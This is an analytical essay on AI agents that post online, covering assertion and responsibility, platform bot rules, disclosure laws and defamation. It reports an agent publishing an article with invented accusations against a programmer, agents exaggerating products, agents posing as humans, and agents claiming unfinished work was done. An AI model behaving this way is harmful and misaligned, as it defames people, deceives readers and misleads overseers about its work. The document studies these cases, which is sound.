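Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) proved in *Noisy talk* that, in the standard uniform case, a small chance of a randomly garbled message can leave both sides better off at almost any level of bias. The errors in their model are unrelated to what the speaker meant to send, whereas the Village agents' errors nearly always made the product sound more impressive, which acts as extra bias.

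The basic model also has no penalty for lying, whereas developers train language models to be honest, which may work like one. Blume and colleagues describe a version by Kartik and others in which such a penalty allows the speaker to reveal everything, provided that the scale has no upper limit. An honest language model could therefore be more believable than its operator, but this advantage would end if the operator replaced it with a less honest one.

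The listeners in the model know how biased the speaker is and correct for it, so the speaker doesn't fool them on average. Real readers may not realise they are reading an agent's posts. If they take "good" at face value, the agent's bias misleads them and also leaves them less informed.

Reputation deters only those who would be harmed by losing it. An agent's output may mention its reputation, but its operator loses the income when readers stop believing the account. An anonymous operator with a hundred accounts has little to lose if readers stop believing one of them.

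Researchers could test how well cheap talk theory fits AI agents by giving an agent a private quality score and a stake of known size, then checking whether its ratings become vaguer as the stake grows. If the ratings stayed accurate at a bias of 0.3, honesty training would be the likely explanation. If the ratings were glowing even at a bias of 0.02, the model would probably tend to give praise regardless of who paid for it.

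## Whether an AI agent can assert, and who answers for it

In the cheap talk model, a message matters only for what a listener can infer from it, but people usually expect more of a speaker. An assertion is a statement that something is so, made in a way that leaves the speaker answerable for its truth. In an article, the agent MJ Rathbun accused the programmer Scott Shambaugh of prejudice. The accusation looked like an assertion, but it is unclear whom Shambaugh could hold answerable for it. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI agent can assert anything and, if it can't, who has to answer for its words.

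### What a speaker must be able to do

In one leading account, the philosopher Timothy Williamson defines assertion by a rule, which Ichikawa (2024) states in *Prescriptive and Evaluative Norms of Assertion* as "assert p only if one knows p". Someone who breaks the rule still makes an assertion, though a faulty one, just as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football. Other versions of the rule require only belief, good evidence or truth. On Williamson's version, a speaker who follows the rule must be able to know things, and most philosophers think knowledge requires belief.

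In Robert Brandom's account of assertion, as Sparrow and Flenady (2025) explain it in *The Testimony Gap*, a person who asserts something commits to defending it with reasons and accepting what follows from it. Someone who says that a pipe is solid copper must also accept that it conducts electricity. The commitment also covers actions. Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who says that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave, and so can't really mean it.

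Between them, the two accounts require a speaker to hold beliefs, respond to correction, retract mistakes and bear some penalty for getting things wrong.

Whether an agent has beliefs is the most disputed of these. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) quotes Bernard Williams's 1973 argument that assertion requires being able to choose to say something one doesn't believe, and that a machine that prints whatever its internal state dictates can only malfunction. *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) replies that a machine can be insincere by design. If a coffee chain pays a satnav's makers to send drivers past its shops, the satnav's "fastest route" is insincere. An agent instructed to praise a token whatever the evidence would be insincere in the same way. But the deceit comes from whoever wrote the instruction, so neither case shows that the machine believes anything.

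*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models can't understand causes, so they can't understand other minds, and so they can't assert. The claim about causes is hard to accept because agents find and fix bugs, which involves working out what caused a fault.

Agents do better on correction and retraction. Williams and Bayne point out that advanced chatbots usually defend a claim when someone challenges it, give reasons, avoid contradicting themselves and withdraw claims that turn out to be unsupported. They therefore do what Brandom's account expects of a speaker, at least within one conversation.

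Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and other people can sanction it for getting things wrong. The sanction requirement is the hardest to meet. According to Williams and Bayne, a sanction requires that people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think some language models meet all but the last condition. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to the complaints, but they aren't bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably need to be conscious, or to care about something, to have anything to lose.

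An agent account is more sensitive to its reputation than the thermometer is. It can read that it has lost karma, write this in its memory file and post differently the next day. If it also has a long-running goal, losing its audience makes that goal harder to reach, which someone might call bad for the agent. But Butlin and Viebahn could say the same of a more elaborate thermometer. The dispute depends on whether having a goal is enough to have an interest, and they don't offer a full theory of interests that would settle it.

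### Whether the same speaker comes back

A commitment means little if no one is still bound by it the next day. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that blame for past acts and promises about future ones both depend on a speaker who persists, and argues that a consistent persona isn't enough for this. A robot would be an easier case if all its memory were in its own hardware, and that hardware ran nothing else and couldn't be backed up. An agent account is nearly the opposite, because anyone with access can copy its files and the model it runs on serves many other agents at the same time.

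Even the persona can disappear without anyone noticing. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave agents a persona, removed it from the standing instructions and later asked "who am I talking to right now?" Some agents answered as Claude, an AI assistant, although the conversation had otherwise carried on as normal. Fifteen earlier exchanges were not enough to preserve the persona, though a rich conversation could sustain it for a while. Personas were very stable when the instructions stayed in place. OpenClaw loads the persona file on every run, so its agents should usually keep their personas until someone edits the file.

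*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) proposes an explicit "identity contract" for agents. The contract lists the properties that should stay the same and who may change them, and the accompanying benchmark tests whether a deployed agent remembers, follows and protects them. An agent that did well on the benchmark would be easier to hold to an earlier promise, even after its operator switched it to a new model.

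An AI agent that could make a promise would still have to keep it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) explains that philosophers call a promise defective if the speaker can't keep it. The paper cites studies in which agents agreed to instructions and then broke them, or reported that they had finished work when they had not.

### Who is speaking, if anyone

If agents can't assert, their posts still need some other description. Williams and Bayne think that simply denying that chatbots assert leaves too much unexplained. People call it a hallucination when a chatbot answers a factual question falsely, but not when the same sentence appears in a short story they asked for. That distinction makes sense only if the chatbot presents some sentences as true. One response is to loosen existing theories of assertion because they are too centred on humans, but Williams and Bayne doubt that even the best theory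 would count current chatbots as full speakers. They propose a category for borderline cases, "proto-assertion", based on how people first learn to assert. This category describes agents' behaviour well, but it doesn't settle what a proto-speaker owes to someone it has wronged.

Nickel proposes that the machine speaks for somebody else. He compares it to a girl whose father sends her to buy wholewheat flour. She chooses the brand and does the talking, but her father is responsible for the purchase. People often act through others, as when a landlord sells a house through an estate agent or a jury announces its verdict through a foreperson (Garcia-Godinez, 2026, *Proxy Responsibility*). Nickel adds that law or custom may have to settle whom a machine speaks for, since a company might otherwise disown its ticket-selling software whenever the software quotes too low a price.

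The proxy view suits posts that an operator reads and approves, or that clearly fall within the agent's instructions. It works less well when the agent posts something the operator didn't expect. If the girl accuses the shopkeeper of theft, her father may have to apologise for her, but he hasn't accused anyone. An operator who tells an agent to write about its coding work has authorised a blog, but it is hard to argue that they have authorised every claim the agent might make about a stranger.

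*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, by Löhr, quotes Green and Michel, who hold that the real speakers are the engineers who designed a system. This is even less plausible for agents. MJ Rathbun ran on models from several providers, so on their view its article would be an accusation by companies that had presumably never heard of Shambaugh.

Sparrow and Flenady treat machine output more like an instrument reading. They borrow Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, but the parrot has not described anything. They argue that a machine's output becomes a reason for belief only when a person vouches for it, and is otherwise "evidentially worthless". This goes too far, since a reliable parrot provides evidence to anyone who has checked its record. If an agent has been right about 95 of the last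 100 bugs it reported, a programmer has good reason to look at the next one, though that record is no evidence that the agent can judge a maintainer's motives.

Fintan Mallory suggests that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, compare this to finding a star by "Orion's belt". The pretence directs people to the right place without anyone having to believe in a hunter in the sky. In the same way, a user can treat a chatbot's output as testimony and learn something true from it. The idea is harder to apply to agent accounts that readers take for people, because those readers aren't pretending. A false accusation from such an account can still mislead them and harm its target.

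### Whether people think a machine can lie

Most people seem less hesitant than philosophers. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) gave 333 Americans a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist who tells a guest that the manager is out while thinking she is in her office. Ken was a person for some participants and a robot for others. In half the stories the manager was in her office, and in the other half she had just left, so Ken's statement was accidentally true.

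| Share who thought that Ken... | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, true statement | Robot, true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| intended to deceive the guest | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

(The last two rows are calculated from Kneer's regression results.)

Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human. The 11-point gap in the first row could be due to chance, but when the statement was true, people were clearly more likely to say that the human had meant to deceive than that the robot had.

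The story makes it easier to call the robot a liar, though, because it gives the robot a human name and describes it as making its own decisions, knowing the manager's habits and "thinking" that she is in. Participants therefore didn't have to decide whether a machine can have beliefs. The experiment shows that people will call a robot a liar once someone has told them what it thinks, but nobody can tell the readers of an agent's blog what the agent thinks. People's willingness to call a robot a liar also doesn't settle the philosophical question, since they say that a car "refuses" to start without meaning it literally.

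In a later study of 498 people, summarised in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, participants disapproved more of a robot that concealed one of its own abilities than of one that lied about something else. People may therefore be more bothered when a machine hides what it is or can do than when it makes an ordinary false statement.

Kneer worries that if people blame the machine, they may excuse the person who used it to deceive. He cites his own experiments, which found this effect. An operator could benefit from presenting a harmful post as the agent's own idea, whether or not it was.

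### The accusation and the apology

If MJ Rathbun's operator neither ordered the article nor read it before it was published, the main views differ on who accused Shambaugh and who later took the accusation back.

| View | Who accused Shambaugh | Who retracted it |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker must have something to lose (Butlin and Viebahn) | Nobody, until a person repeated the charge | Nobody |
| The agent speaks as a proxy (Nickel) | The operator, if its instructions covered such an article, and otherwise nobody | The operator, on the same condition |
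| Proto-assertion (Williams and Bayne) | The agent, in a limited sense | The agent, in the same sense |
| Make-believe (Mallory) | The agent, but only in the readers' pretence | The agent, in the same pretence |

Saying that nobody asserted the article's charge against Shambaugh means only that no speaker vouched for it. That answer sounds absurd when given to the person named in the article, and the charge can still harm him. Readers who repeated it in their own comments did assert it, and Shambaugh could ask them for their evidence.

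The retraction was incomplete on any of these views. Under Brandom's account, someone who withdraws a claim should also stop acting on it, but the article stayed online. The agent's apology called the article "personal and unfair" without identifying which details were invented.

Magnus and colleagues judge apologies by twelve features that the philosopher Nick Smith finds in the most serious ones, including acknowledging the facts, accepting responsibility, regretting the act unconditionally, promising to reform, and feeling sorrow or guilt. They conclude that a chatbot can offer at most a "rote" apology, like the recording that apologises to callers on hold. A chatbot will often apologise simply because a user complains, whether or not it has made a mistake. Make-believe doesn't help, because users learn nothing about the rest of the world by pretending that a chatbot is sorry.

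Part of their argument applies less well to agents. They doubt that chatbots can form long-term plans, partly because many lose everything when the user closes the window. But an OpenClaw agent can write "read the project's rules before contributing" in a file that it loads on every run, which gives a promise to reform some practical value. MJ Rathbun's log, however, contained the opposite lesson. Which lesson the agent saved to its files, and whether it then followed that lesson, would be better evidence of reform than the wording of its apology.

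Only the operator could have met all twelve of Smith's conditions, but its apology was conditional and anonymous. A correction at the top of the article listing the false claims would have helped readers more than either apology, and its usefulness would not have depended on anyone feeling remorse.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described cases in which a learning machine causes harm and nobody seems to be responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. In one of his examples, which Löhr quotes, a lift that learns from traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses an important meeting, and the company loses money. People normally have to answer only for things they could have foreseen or prevented, and the manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned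 to do.

Löhr argues that talking machines create a more personal responsibility gap. Someone who makes a promise or an assertion owes something to the person they are speaking to. Suppose a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa agrees to turn on the oven at six and doesn't. Löhr thinks Amazon is responsible for selling a working product but not for each thing the product says while it is still learning. The user has good reason to complain, but the only apparent target is a machine that can't be responsible. Löhr concludes that people must either broaden their idea of responsibility to include some chatbots or accept that chatbots don't really speak, and he prefers the first option.

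MJ Rathbun's article seems to leave a similar gap in responsibility, with more at stake. The operator says it didn't know about the article, the models' developers didn't choose to publish it, and the agent couldn't pay compensation.

Two of Löhr's own points make this gap narrower than it looks. He separates cases in which nobody is responsible from cases in which someone is but other people don't know who. Shambaugh's difficulty in finding the operator was of the second kind. Löhr also accepts that lack of control does not excuse someone who was negligent. The operator gave an agent a combative persona, or let it develop one, and told it to answer comments without asking. The operator could hardly have predicted this particular article, but a hostile post about somebody was foreseeable.

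### Ways to close the gap

The simplest proposal is to make operators answer for everything their agents say. Sparrow and Flenady quote Carissa Véliz, who writes that people are "fully responsible for the tools they create and use", and Joanna Bryson, who ordinarily blames the operator and thinks the manufacturer shares the blame only when the product is defective. Operators choose to run agents and can stop them, so this rule would encourage them to watch what their agents do. The objection is that it holds people to claims they never made and may have had no way to check. That is a good reason not to call the operator a liar, but a weaker reason not to make the operator pay compensation, since a dog's owner may owe compensation for a bite they didn't order.

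Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that this will be enough as agents work for longer with less supervision. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which identifies a lasting agent with consistent goals. They propose the "A-corp", a kind of company that humans own but AI agents run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued, and its actions would have legal force only with a digital certificate. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the agents running an A-corp would have reason to avoid having to pay damages and to share control only with agents that share their goals. A-corps that made bad choices would run out of money.

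This solves the thin problem much more convincingly than the thick one. With a register of owners, Shambaugh would have had the owner's name on the first day. The argument about incentives depends on agents planning far enough ahead to protect their assets, but MJ Rathbun's output went from attack to apology within a day.

Sanctions might work on such agents even if Butlin and Viebahn are right that machines have no interests. Arbel and colleagues say that their proposal doesn't depend on consciousness. It requires only that agents change their behaviour when they stand to lose resources, as the thermometer changes its behaviour when people press its button. An A-corp could therefore be easy to deter and still be unable to assert anything.

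An agent that can be fined needs money to pay the fine. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests a "digital peculium", named after the fund that a Roman master let a slave manage. An agent would need money in a protected account, or insurance, before it could operate. Insurance is probably better for rare but serious harm. Suppose one agent in 1,000 causes $50,000 of damage each year. If each agent had deposited $50, the victim could collect only $50, because the other deposits belong to agents that did nothing wrong. If each agent instead paid an insurer $50 a year, the premiums would cover the whole loss, not counting the insurer's costs.

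*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that a penalized agent could still copy itself and obtain new credentials. This is the old problem of identities that are easy to replace, and the remedy is again to register the human owner.

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap to close. Löhr cites Daniel Tigard and Sebastian Köhler, who think many supposed gaps are just accidents, for which people shouldn't expect to find someone to blame. Löhr answers that nobody can describe a conversation with a chatbot without talking of promises and claims, which imply that someone is committed to them. But people can describe what a thing appears to say without holding anyone to it, as they do with a parrot. "Accident" seems about the right word for a wrong film time or a forgotten oven.

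It fits the attack on Shambaugh less well, because the harm continued after people knew about it. Even if nobody was to blame when the article appeared, the operator knew about the problem once the complaints came in, and leaving the article online from then on was the operator's own decision.

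## Platform rules, disclosure laws and liability

A court can decide who is liable for an agent's post without deciding whether the agent asserted anything. It looks for the person or company that ran the agent, supplied it or hosted the post. As of December 2026, EU law requires most AI systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI. California's older bot law applies only when someone uses a bot to deceive people about a purchase or a vote. X requires automated accounts to name their operator, which neither law does. But platforms struggle to find the accounts that ignore their rules.

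### What the platforms require

X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, allow bots to post news, alerts or entertainment, but ban automated likes and unsolicited replies. An AI bot needs X's written approval before it replies to people, and even an approved bot may not pose as a person. X's developer documentation also requires automated accounts to show an "Automated" label, state in their bio that they are bots and who operates them, and link to an account that a human manages.

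An operator could easily miss the label rule. X's *About automated account labels* attributes it to the automation rules, but the April text of those rules doesn't mention a label. The requirement appears in the documentation for developers who use X's official programming interface. An OpenClaw agent that posts by clicking around the website doesn't use that interface, and X bans posting this way and may permanently suspend accounts for it.

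Reddit also allows bots. In March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced an "App" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways. Developers get the label by registering with Reddit. PPC Land (2026) reports that an account that behaves suspiciously may have to confirm that a person is behind it. Reddit was considering three methods. A passkey shows only that somebody performed a physical action. A biometric service such as World ID can show that an account belongs to a distinct person without revealing a name. Reddit would ask for government ID only where the law requires it. Huffman's announcement did not cover AI-written text that a person submits, though individual communities can restrict it.

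GitHub puts the most emphasis on responsibility. Under its terms of April 2026, a bot may not register an account, but a human may set up a "machine account" by accepting the terms for it and taking responsibility for what it does. Several people may direct the account, but its owner remains responsible for it. The owner of a free account has to provide a valid email address but not a real name, so GitHub may not know who is responsible for an account like MJ Rathbun's.

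Meta mostly regulates realistic media. It may require an "AI info" label on realistic video and audio, but doesn't require one on images. On 31 August 2026, Instagram announced an "AI-generated profile" label for accounts that present an AI-generated person as their owner. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026) reports that unlabelled profiles can lose their place in recommendations, and that their owners can appeal or add the label to get it back. An agent that posts only text under a cartoon avatar would probably need neither label.

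The Effective Altruism Forum, which let the AI Village's agents join, shows how a small site can handle this.

| Site | Does it allow agents? | Who must the account name? | Label | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes, with approval for AI replies | Its operator, plus a linked human-run account | "Automated" | Reduced visibility, suspension |
| Reddit | Yes, within its rules | Nobody publicly; the developer registers with Reddit | "App" | Human checks, restriction, removal |
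| Instagram | The label rules don't ban them | Nobody | "AI-generated profile", if the account presents an AI-made person | Loss of recommendations |
| GitHub | Yes, if a human sets up the account | Nobody publicly; the owner gives an email address | None in the account terms | Removal of content, closure of the account |
| Effective Altruism Forum | It admitted the Village's agents | The agent volunteered its operator's name | "(bot)" in the account name | Mostly other users' votes and complaints |

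### Human checks and removals

In October 2026, X began sending "liveness checks" to accounts that its systems flag as possible bots. According to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026), the user has to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, and will soon be able to wave a hand at the camera instead.

These checks show that a person is available, but not that the person writes the posts. An operator could pass one in ten seconds and then leave the agent to post unsupervised. The University of Zurich's secret accounts on Reddit would probably have passed too, since researchers were running them.

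Checks also affect many real people when agents are a small minority of accounts. Suppose a site has 100 million accounts, of which 1 million are undisclosed agents, and its software flags 95 per cent of the agents and only 1 per cent of the people. It would flag 950,000 agents and 990,000 people, so more than half of the requests for a selfie would go to people. Reddit users raised this problem in March. One said she lost her Instagram account after it was wrongly flagged as a bot, and couldn't recover it even after sending videos of herself. Others worried that people would report accounts as bots for posting opinions they disliked.

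The removal figures that platforms publish don't measure compliance. Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, and X removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts in July 2026, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Both numbers would rise if detection improved or if more bots arrived, and neither shows how many undisclosed agents remain.

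The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita investigated 25 Instagram accounts where AI-made doctors and healers promoted supplements and other dubious health products, according to RMIT's misinformation newsletter *The Repost* (2026). Meta had given these accounts its "verified" badge, and together they had about 390 million views. Maldita searched specifically for such accounts, so its findings can't be used to estimate the rate of violations. The investigation also took place before Instagram introduced its new label, so it didn't test the current rule. An audit would need either a random sample of accounts and access to the platform's posting records, or test accounts that researchers set up with the platform's permission to see how many it catches.

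### California's test of intent

California's bot law, SB 1001, has been in force since July 2019. Section 17941 of the state's Business and Professions Code makes it unlawful to use a bot online with the intent to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the person using the bot also aims to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a commercial purchase or sale or influence a vote in an election. Someone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot isn't liable. The law imposes no duty on platforms.

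SB 1001 defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the work of a person. That probably excludes an account at the approved level, where a human reads and sends each draft. An unwatched agent clearly counts as a bot, but the law also requires intent to deceive, and if the agent invents a nursing career on its own, there may be no person who had that intent. The law works best against an operator who writes "say you are a nurse" in the persona file and then lets the agent post without review.

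California's bot disclosure law sets no penalty of its own, but public prosecutors can enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. AB 410, a 2025 bill, proposed dropping the disclosure law's intent test and requiring bots to identify themselves when they first contacted someone and to answer truthfully if asked what they were.

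### The EU's duty to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. Nobody has to prove an intention to deceive. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments made in July, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date.

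Providers of generative systems must also mark their output, including text, in a way that machines can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and newer ones had no grace period (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Disclosure is not required where the use of AI is "obvious" to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, given the context. The European Commission advises reading this exception narrowly because it deprives people of information. An account called "Support Bot" on a shop's website would probably qualify, but an agent called Michael Chen that asks for an interview would not.

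The Act doesn't use the word "agent", but the Commission's guidelines do. Conventus Law reports that under the draft guidelines, if a provider can't reliably tell when its agent will interact with a person, the agent would have to disclose what it is wherever such contact is reasonably foreseeable. The adopted guidelines, from 20 July, list AI agents among the systems covered, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Another firm, William Fry, notes that the Commission's examples include bots on social networks.

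The provider of an OpenClaw agent is harder to identify. One company supplies the model, volunteers write the scaffold and the operator puts them together. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so an operator who assembles an agent could be its provider. Free and open-source software isn't exempt from Article 50. But no court has yet applied these definitions to a hobbyist who runs an agent.

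Organisations that use AI, which the Act calls deployers, must also disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose the text if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That exception would help Journal Métro, whose editor checks every draft, but not Redazione Zero, where nobody approves the stories. Purely personal use is exempt. Platforms that only pass on other people's content aren't deployers, according to Covington's summary of the draft guidelines, although the Commission encourages them to preserve labels.

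### China and the newer state laws

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require AI services to put visible labels on synthetic text, images, audio and video where these could mislead the public, and to put hidden labels in the files' metadata. Users who publish such content must declare it. Platforms must check the metadata and add a notice that the content is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being so, depending on what they find. If a user asks, a service may provide content without the visible label, but it must explain the user's duties and keep records for at least six months. Regulators impose penalties under existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

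This puts far more work on platforms than Article 50 does. An agent's operator could still strip the metadata and declare nothing, but the platform would then have its own duty to look for signs of AI.

Several US states have passed narrower laws. Since 2025, Maine has prohibited the use of chatbots in trade in ways that would mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they were talking to a human, unless the consumer is told otherwise. Utah requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI in a consumer transaction when the customer clearly asks. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, so it fits characters like Meta's Big sis Billie better than agents that post in public. It lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has required advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers since June 2026.

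| Law | What triggers the duty | Who bears it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | Intent to mislead for a sale or a vote | Whoever uses the bot | Up to $2,500 per violation, under another law |
| EU Article 50 | Direct interaction, deepfakes or public-interest text | Provider or deployer, depending on the duty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| China's 2025 measures | Publication of synthetic content | AI service, user and platform | Under existing laws |
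| Maine's chatbot law | A consumer could reasonably be misled | Whoever uses the chatbot in trade | Under the state's unfair trade practices law |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | A customer clearly asks | The business | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation |

### Two undisclosed agents

Suppose a campaign consultant sets up an agent account that poses as a nurse and urges people to vote for a candidate. It posts only text and replies to strangers. Another operator's agent praises a memecoin without revealing that it is software or that its operator owns 5 per cent of the supply.

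| Rule | The "nurse" | The memecoin promoter |
|---|---|---|
| X's rules | Broken: no label, no named operator, poses as human | Broken for lack of a label and a named operator |
| California SB 1001 | Broken, if the consultant intended the deception | Unclear |
| EU Article 50 | Broken, unless its use of AI is obvious | Broken if it talks to people, with the same exception |
| China's measures | Broken if the posts carry no label | Broken if the posts carry no label |
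| Maine and Utah | Neither applies, because nothing is for sale | Maine's may apply; Utah's only if a customer asks |

The nurse's story matters because SB 1001 applies only if there is deception about the message's content as well as the account's identity. "I have seen what these cuts do on my ward" is false because there is no nurse or ward. If the agent only made accurate arguments about the candidate's record, the consultant could argue that nobody was deceived about the content. The law wouldn't apply if the agent argued about abortion in a year without a relevant election.

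SB 1001 might not apply to the memecoin promoter, because the law covers the sale of "goods or services", and a token with no product behind it may be neither.

Other laws would cover some of what these leave out. The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires political advertisements to show who sponsored them. The consultant's posts could qualify even though nobody paid a platform to carry them. US federal election rules are weaker because they mainly require "paid for by" notices on online messages that someone pays to place or promote.

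Article 91 of MiCA, the EU's crypto-asset regulation, fits the memecoin case more closely than any AI law. Under this article, taking a position in a traded crypto-asset, voicing an opinion about it in the media and profiting from the effect on its price is market manipulation unless the conflict of interest is properly disclosed. The rule applies whether a person or a program wrote the opinion. An agent that disclosed that it was AI but not that its operator held the tokens could comply with Article 50 of the AI Act and still break this rule.

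### Defamation and what the operator knew

Disclosure rules would have done little for Scott Shambaugh, who already knew that MJ Rathbun was an agent. His obvious legal remedy would be a defamation claim. In the United States, he would have to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about him, was at fault in doing so and harmed his reputation. The article's remarks about his ego and insecurity are probably opinions, which are hard to sue over. He would have a better chance with the details it invented and presented as fact.

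Agents complicate the fault requirement in defamation law. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials, and later public figures, have had to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An operator who never read an agent's article can't have known that anything in it was false, so the rule rewards operators for not checking. The Supreme Court has held that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as recklessness, but the operator would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

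A private person usually needs to prove only negligence. A volunteer maintainer would probably count as private, though a defendant might argue that the maintainer had entered a public controversy over AI contributions. A maintainer who counted as private would have to show that the operator had not supervised the agent with reasonable care, and the instruction to answer comments without asking would be useful evidence.

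Employers can be liable for an employee's libel even if they were careful themselves, but that rule doesn't transfer easily to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, says a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense, so a plaintiff has to show that the operator was at fault.

The operator's legal position worsened once the complaints arrived. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, another summary of the law, someone who knows of defamatory material on property they control, and intentionally and unreasonably leaves it there, can be liable for its continued publication. A California court applied this idea in 1952 to a bar whose staff had not removed an insulting message about a woman from a toilet wall. Courts might not extend the rule to blogs.

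In the best-known US ruling on AI defamation, a Georgia court found for OpenAI in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and didn't believe the claim, and partly because Walters hadn't shown negligence or any harm. The ruling would offer little reassurance to the operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun, whose article was public and was believed by some readers.

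### Platform immunity and AB 316

Shambaugh could not easily sue GitHub or a blog host over the article. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a platform, or one of its users, as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Platforms keep this protection even if they leave a false post online after a complaint. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, a host loses its protection if it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly.

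Section 230's protection ends when the platform helps to create the content. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content. Meta supplies the model behind its characters and xAI supplies Grok, so neither company can easily claim that the output is someone else's. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection, but the court did not decide the point.

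Section 230 also protects "users", so an independent operator might claim to be a user who merely passed on information from the model's developer. That argument should fail if the operator wrote the persona file, chose the task and gave the agent its blog, because those choices helped to develop the article. It would be stronger for someone who ran a standard agent with its default settings.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument in a 2024 Canadian case, suggesting that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about refunds. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

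Under AB 316, a plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, and a defendant may still dispute causation, foreseeability or others' share of the blame. This leaves operators considerable room to defend themselves in defamation cases. They can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but they can argue that they didn't know about the article and had no reason to expect it, and both arguments may rest on the same facts. The law will probably matter more in ordinary negligence cases, where knowledge is less important than whether the operator took reasonable care. In consumer protection cases, Utah similarly bars a business from blaming its generative AI for an unlawful statement.

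### Endorsements and hidden stakes

The US Federal Trade Commission treats undisclosed paid endorsements as deceptive. Its Endorsement Guides require a clear disclosure of any "material connection", such as payment or ownership, that would affect how people judge the endorsement. Since 2023, the guides have covered endorsers who only appear to be individuals, including AI-generated influencers.

An agent that recommends a token as an apparently independent commentator should therefore disclose its operator's holdings. An "Automated" label isn't enough, because readers still wouldn't know about the operator's financial interest. An account that openly exists to promote its own token, such as a mascot, doesn't need the same disclosure because its connection to the token is already plain. Readers would see its posts as advertising, which still has to be truthful.

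Section 17(b) of the Securities Act sets a stricter rule, banning people from promoting a security for payment without disclosing the payment and its amount. The Securities and Exchange Commission used it in 2022 against Kim Kardashian, who paid $1.26 million to settle charges over a crypto promotion. But the Commission's staff said in February 2025 that typical memecoins are not securities, so the FTC's general rules and fraud laws are more likely than section 17(b) to apply to a promoter of a coin like GOAT.

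### The dispute over labels

The argument for labels is that readers judge a claim partly by its source, and a label gives them information about that source with almost no effort from the operator. More than 190 organisations, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary code to help them comply with the EU's rules. But disclosure can reduce trust in honest agents, so some operators have a commercial reason to avoid it.

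One objection to labels is that they help deceivers. Readers who come to expect labels on AI accounts may assume that every unlabelled account is human, which RMIT describes as a possible "boomerang effect". Suppose 200 accounts out of 1,000 are agents and half of them add a label. Only 100 of the 900 unlabelled accounts are then agents, so the chance that an unlabelled account is an agent falls from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent. Readers can reasonably be less suspicious of unlabelled accounts, but they should not assume that all of them are human. The agents that remain unlabelled may also be those whose operators have the most to hide.

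Labels may not work even when people see them. RMIT cites an experiment in which people still relied on information from a deepfake video after learning it was fake. Other studies found that labels made readers more sceptical and less willing to share an article. The human rights group WITNESS wants labels that record where content came from and how it has been altered. The equivalent for an agent account would show who runs it and whether a person approves its posts.

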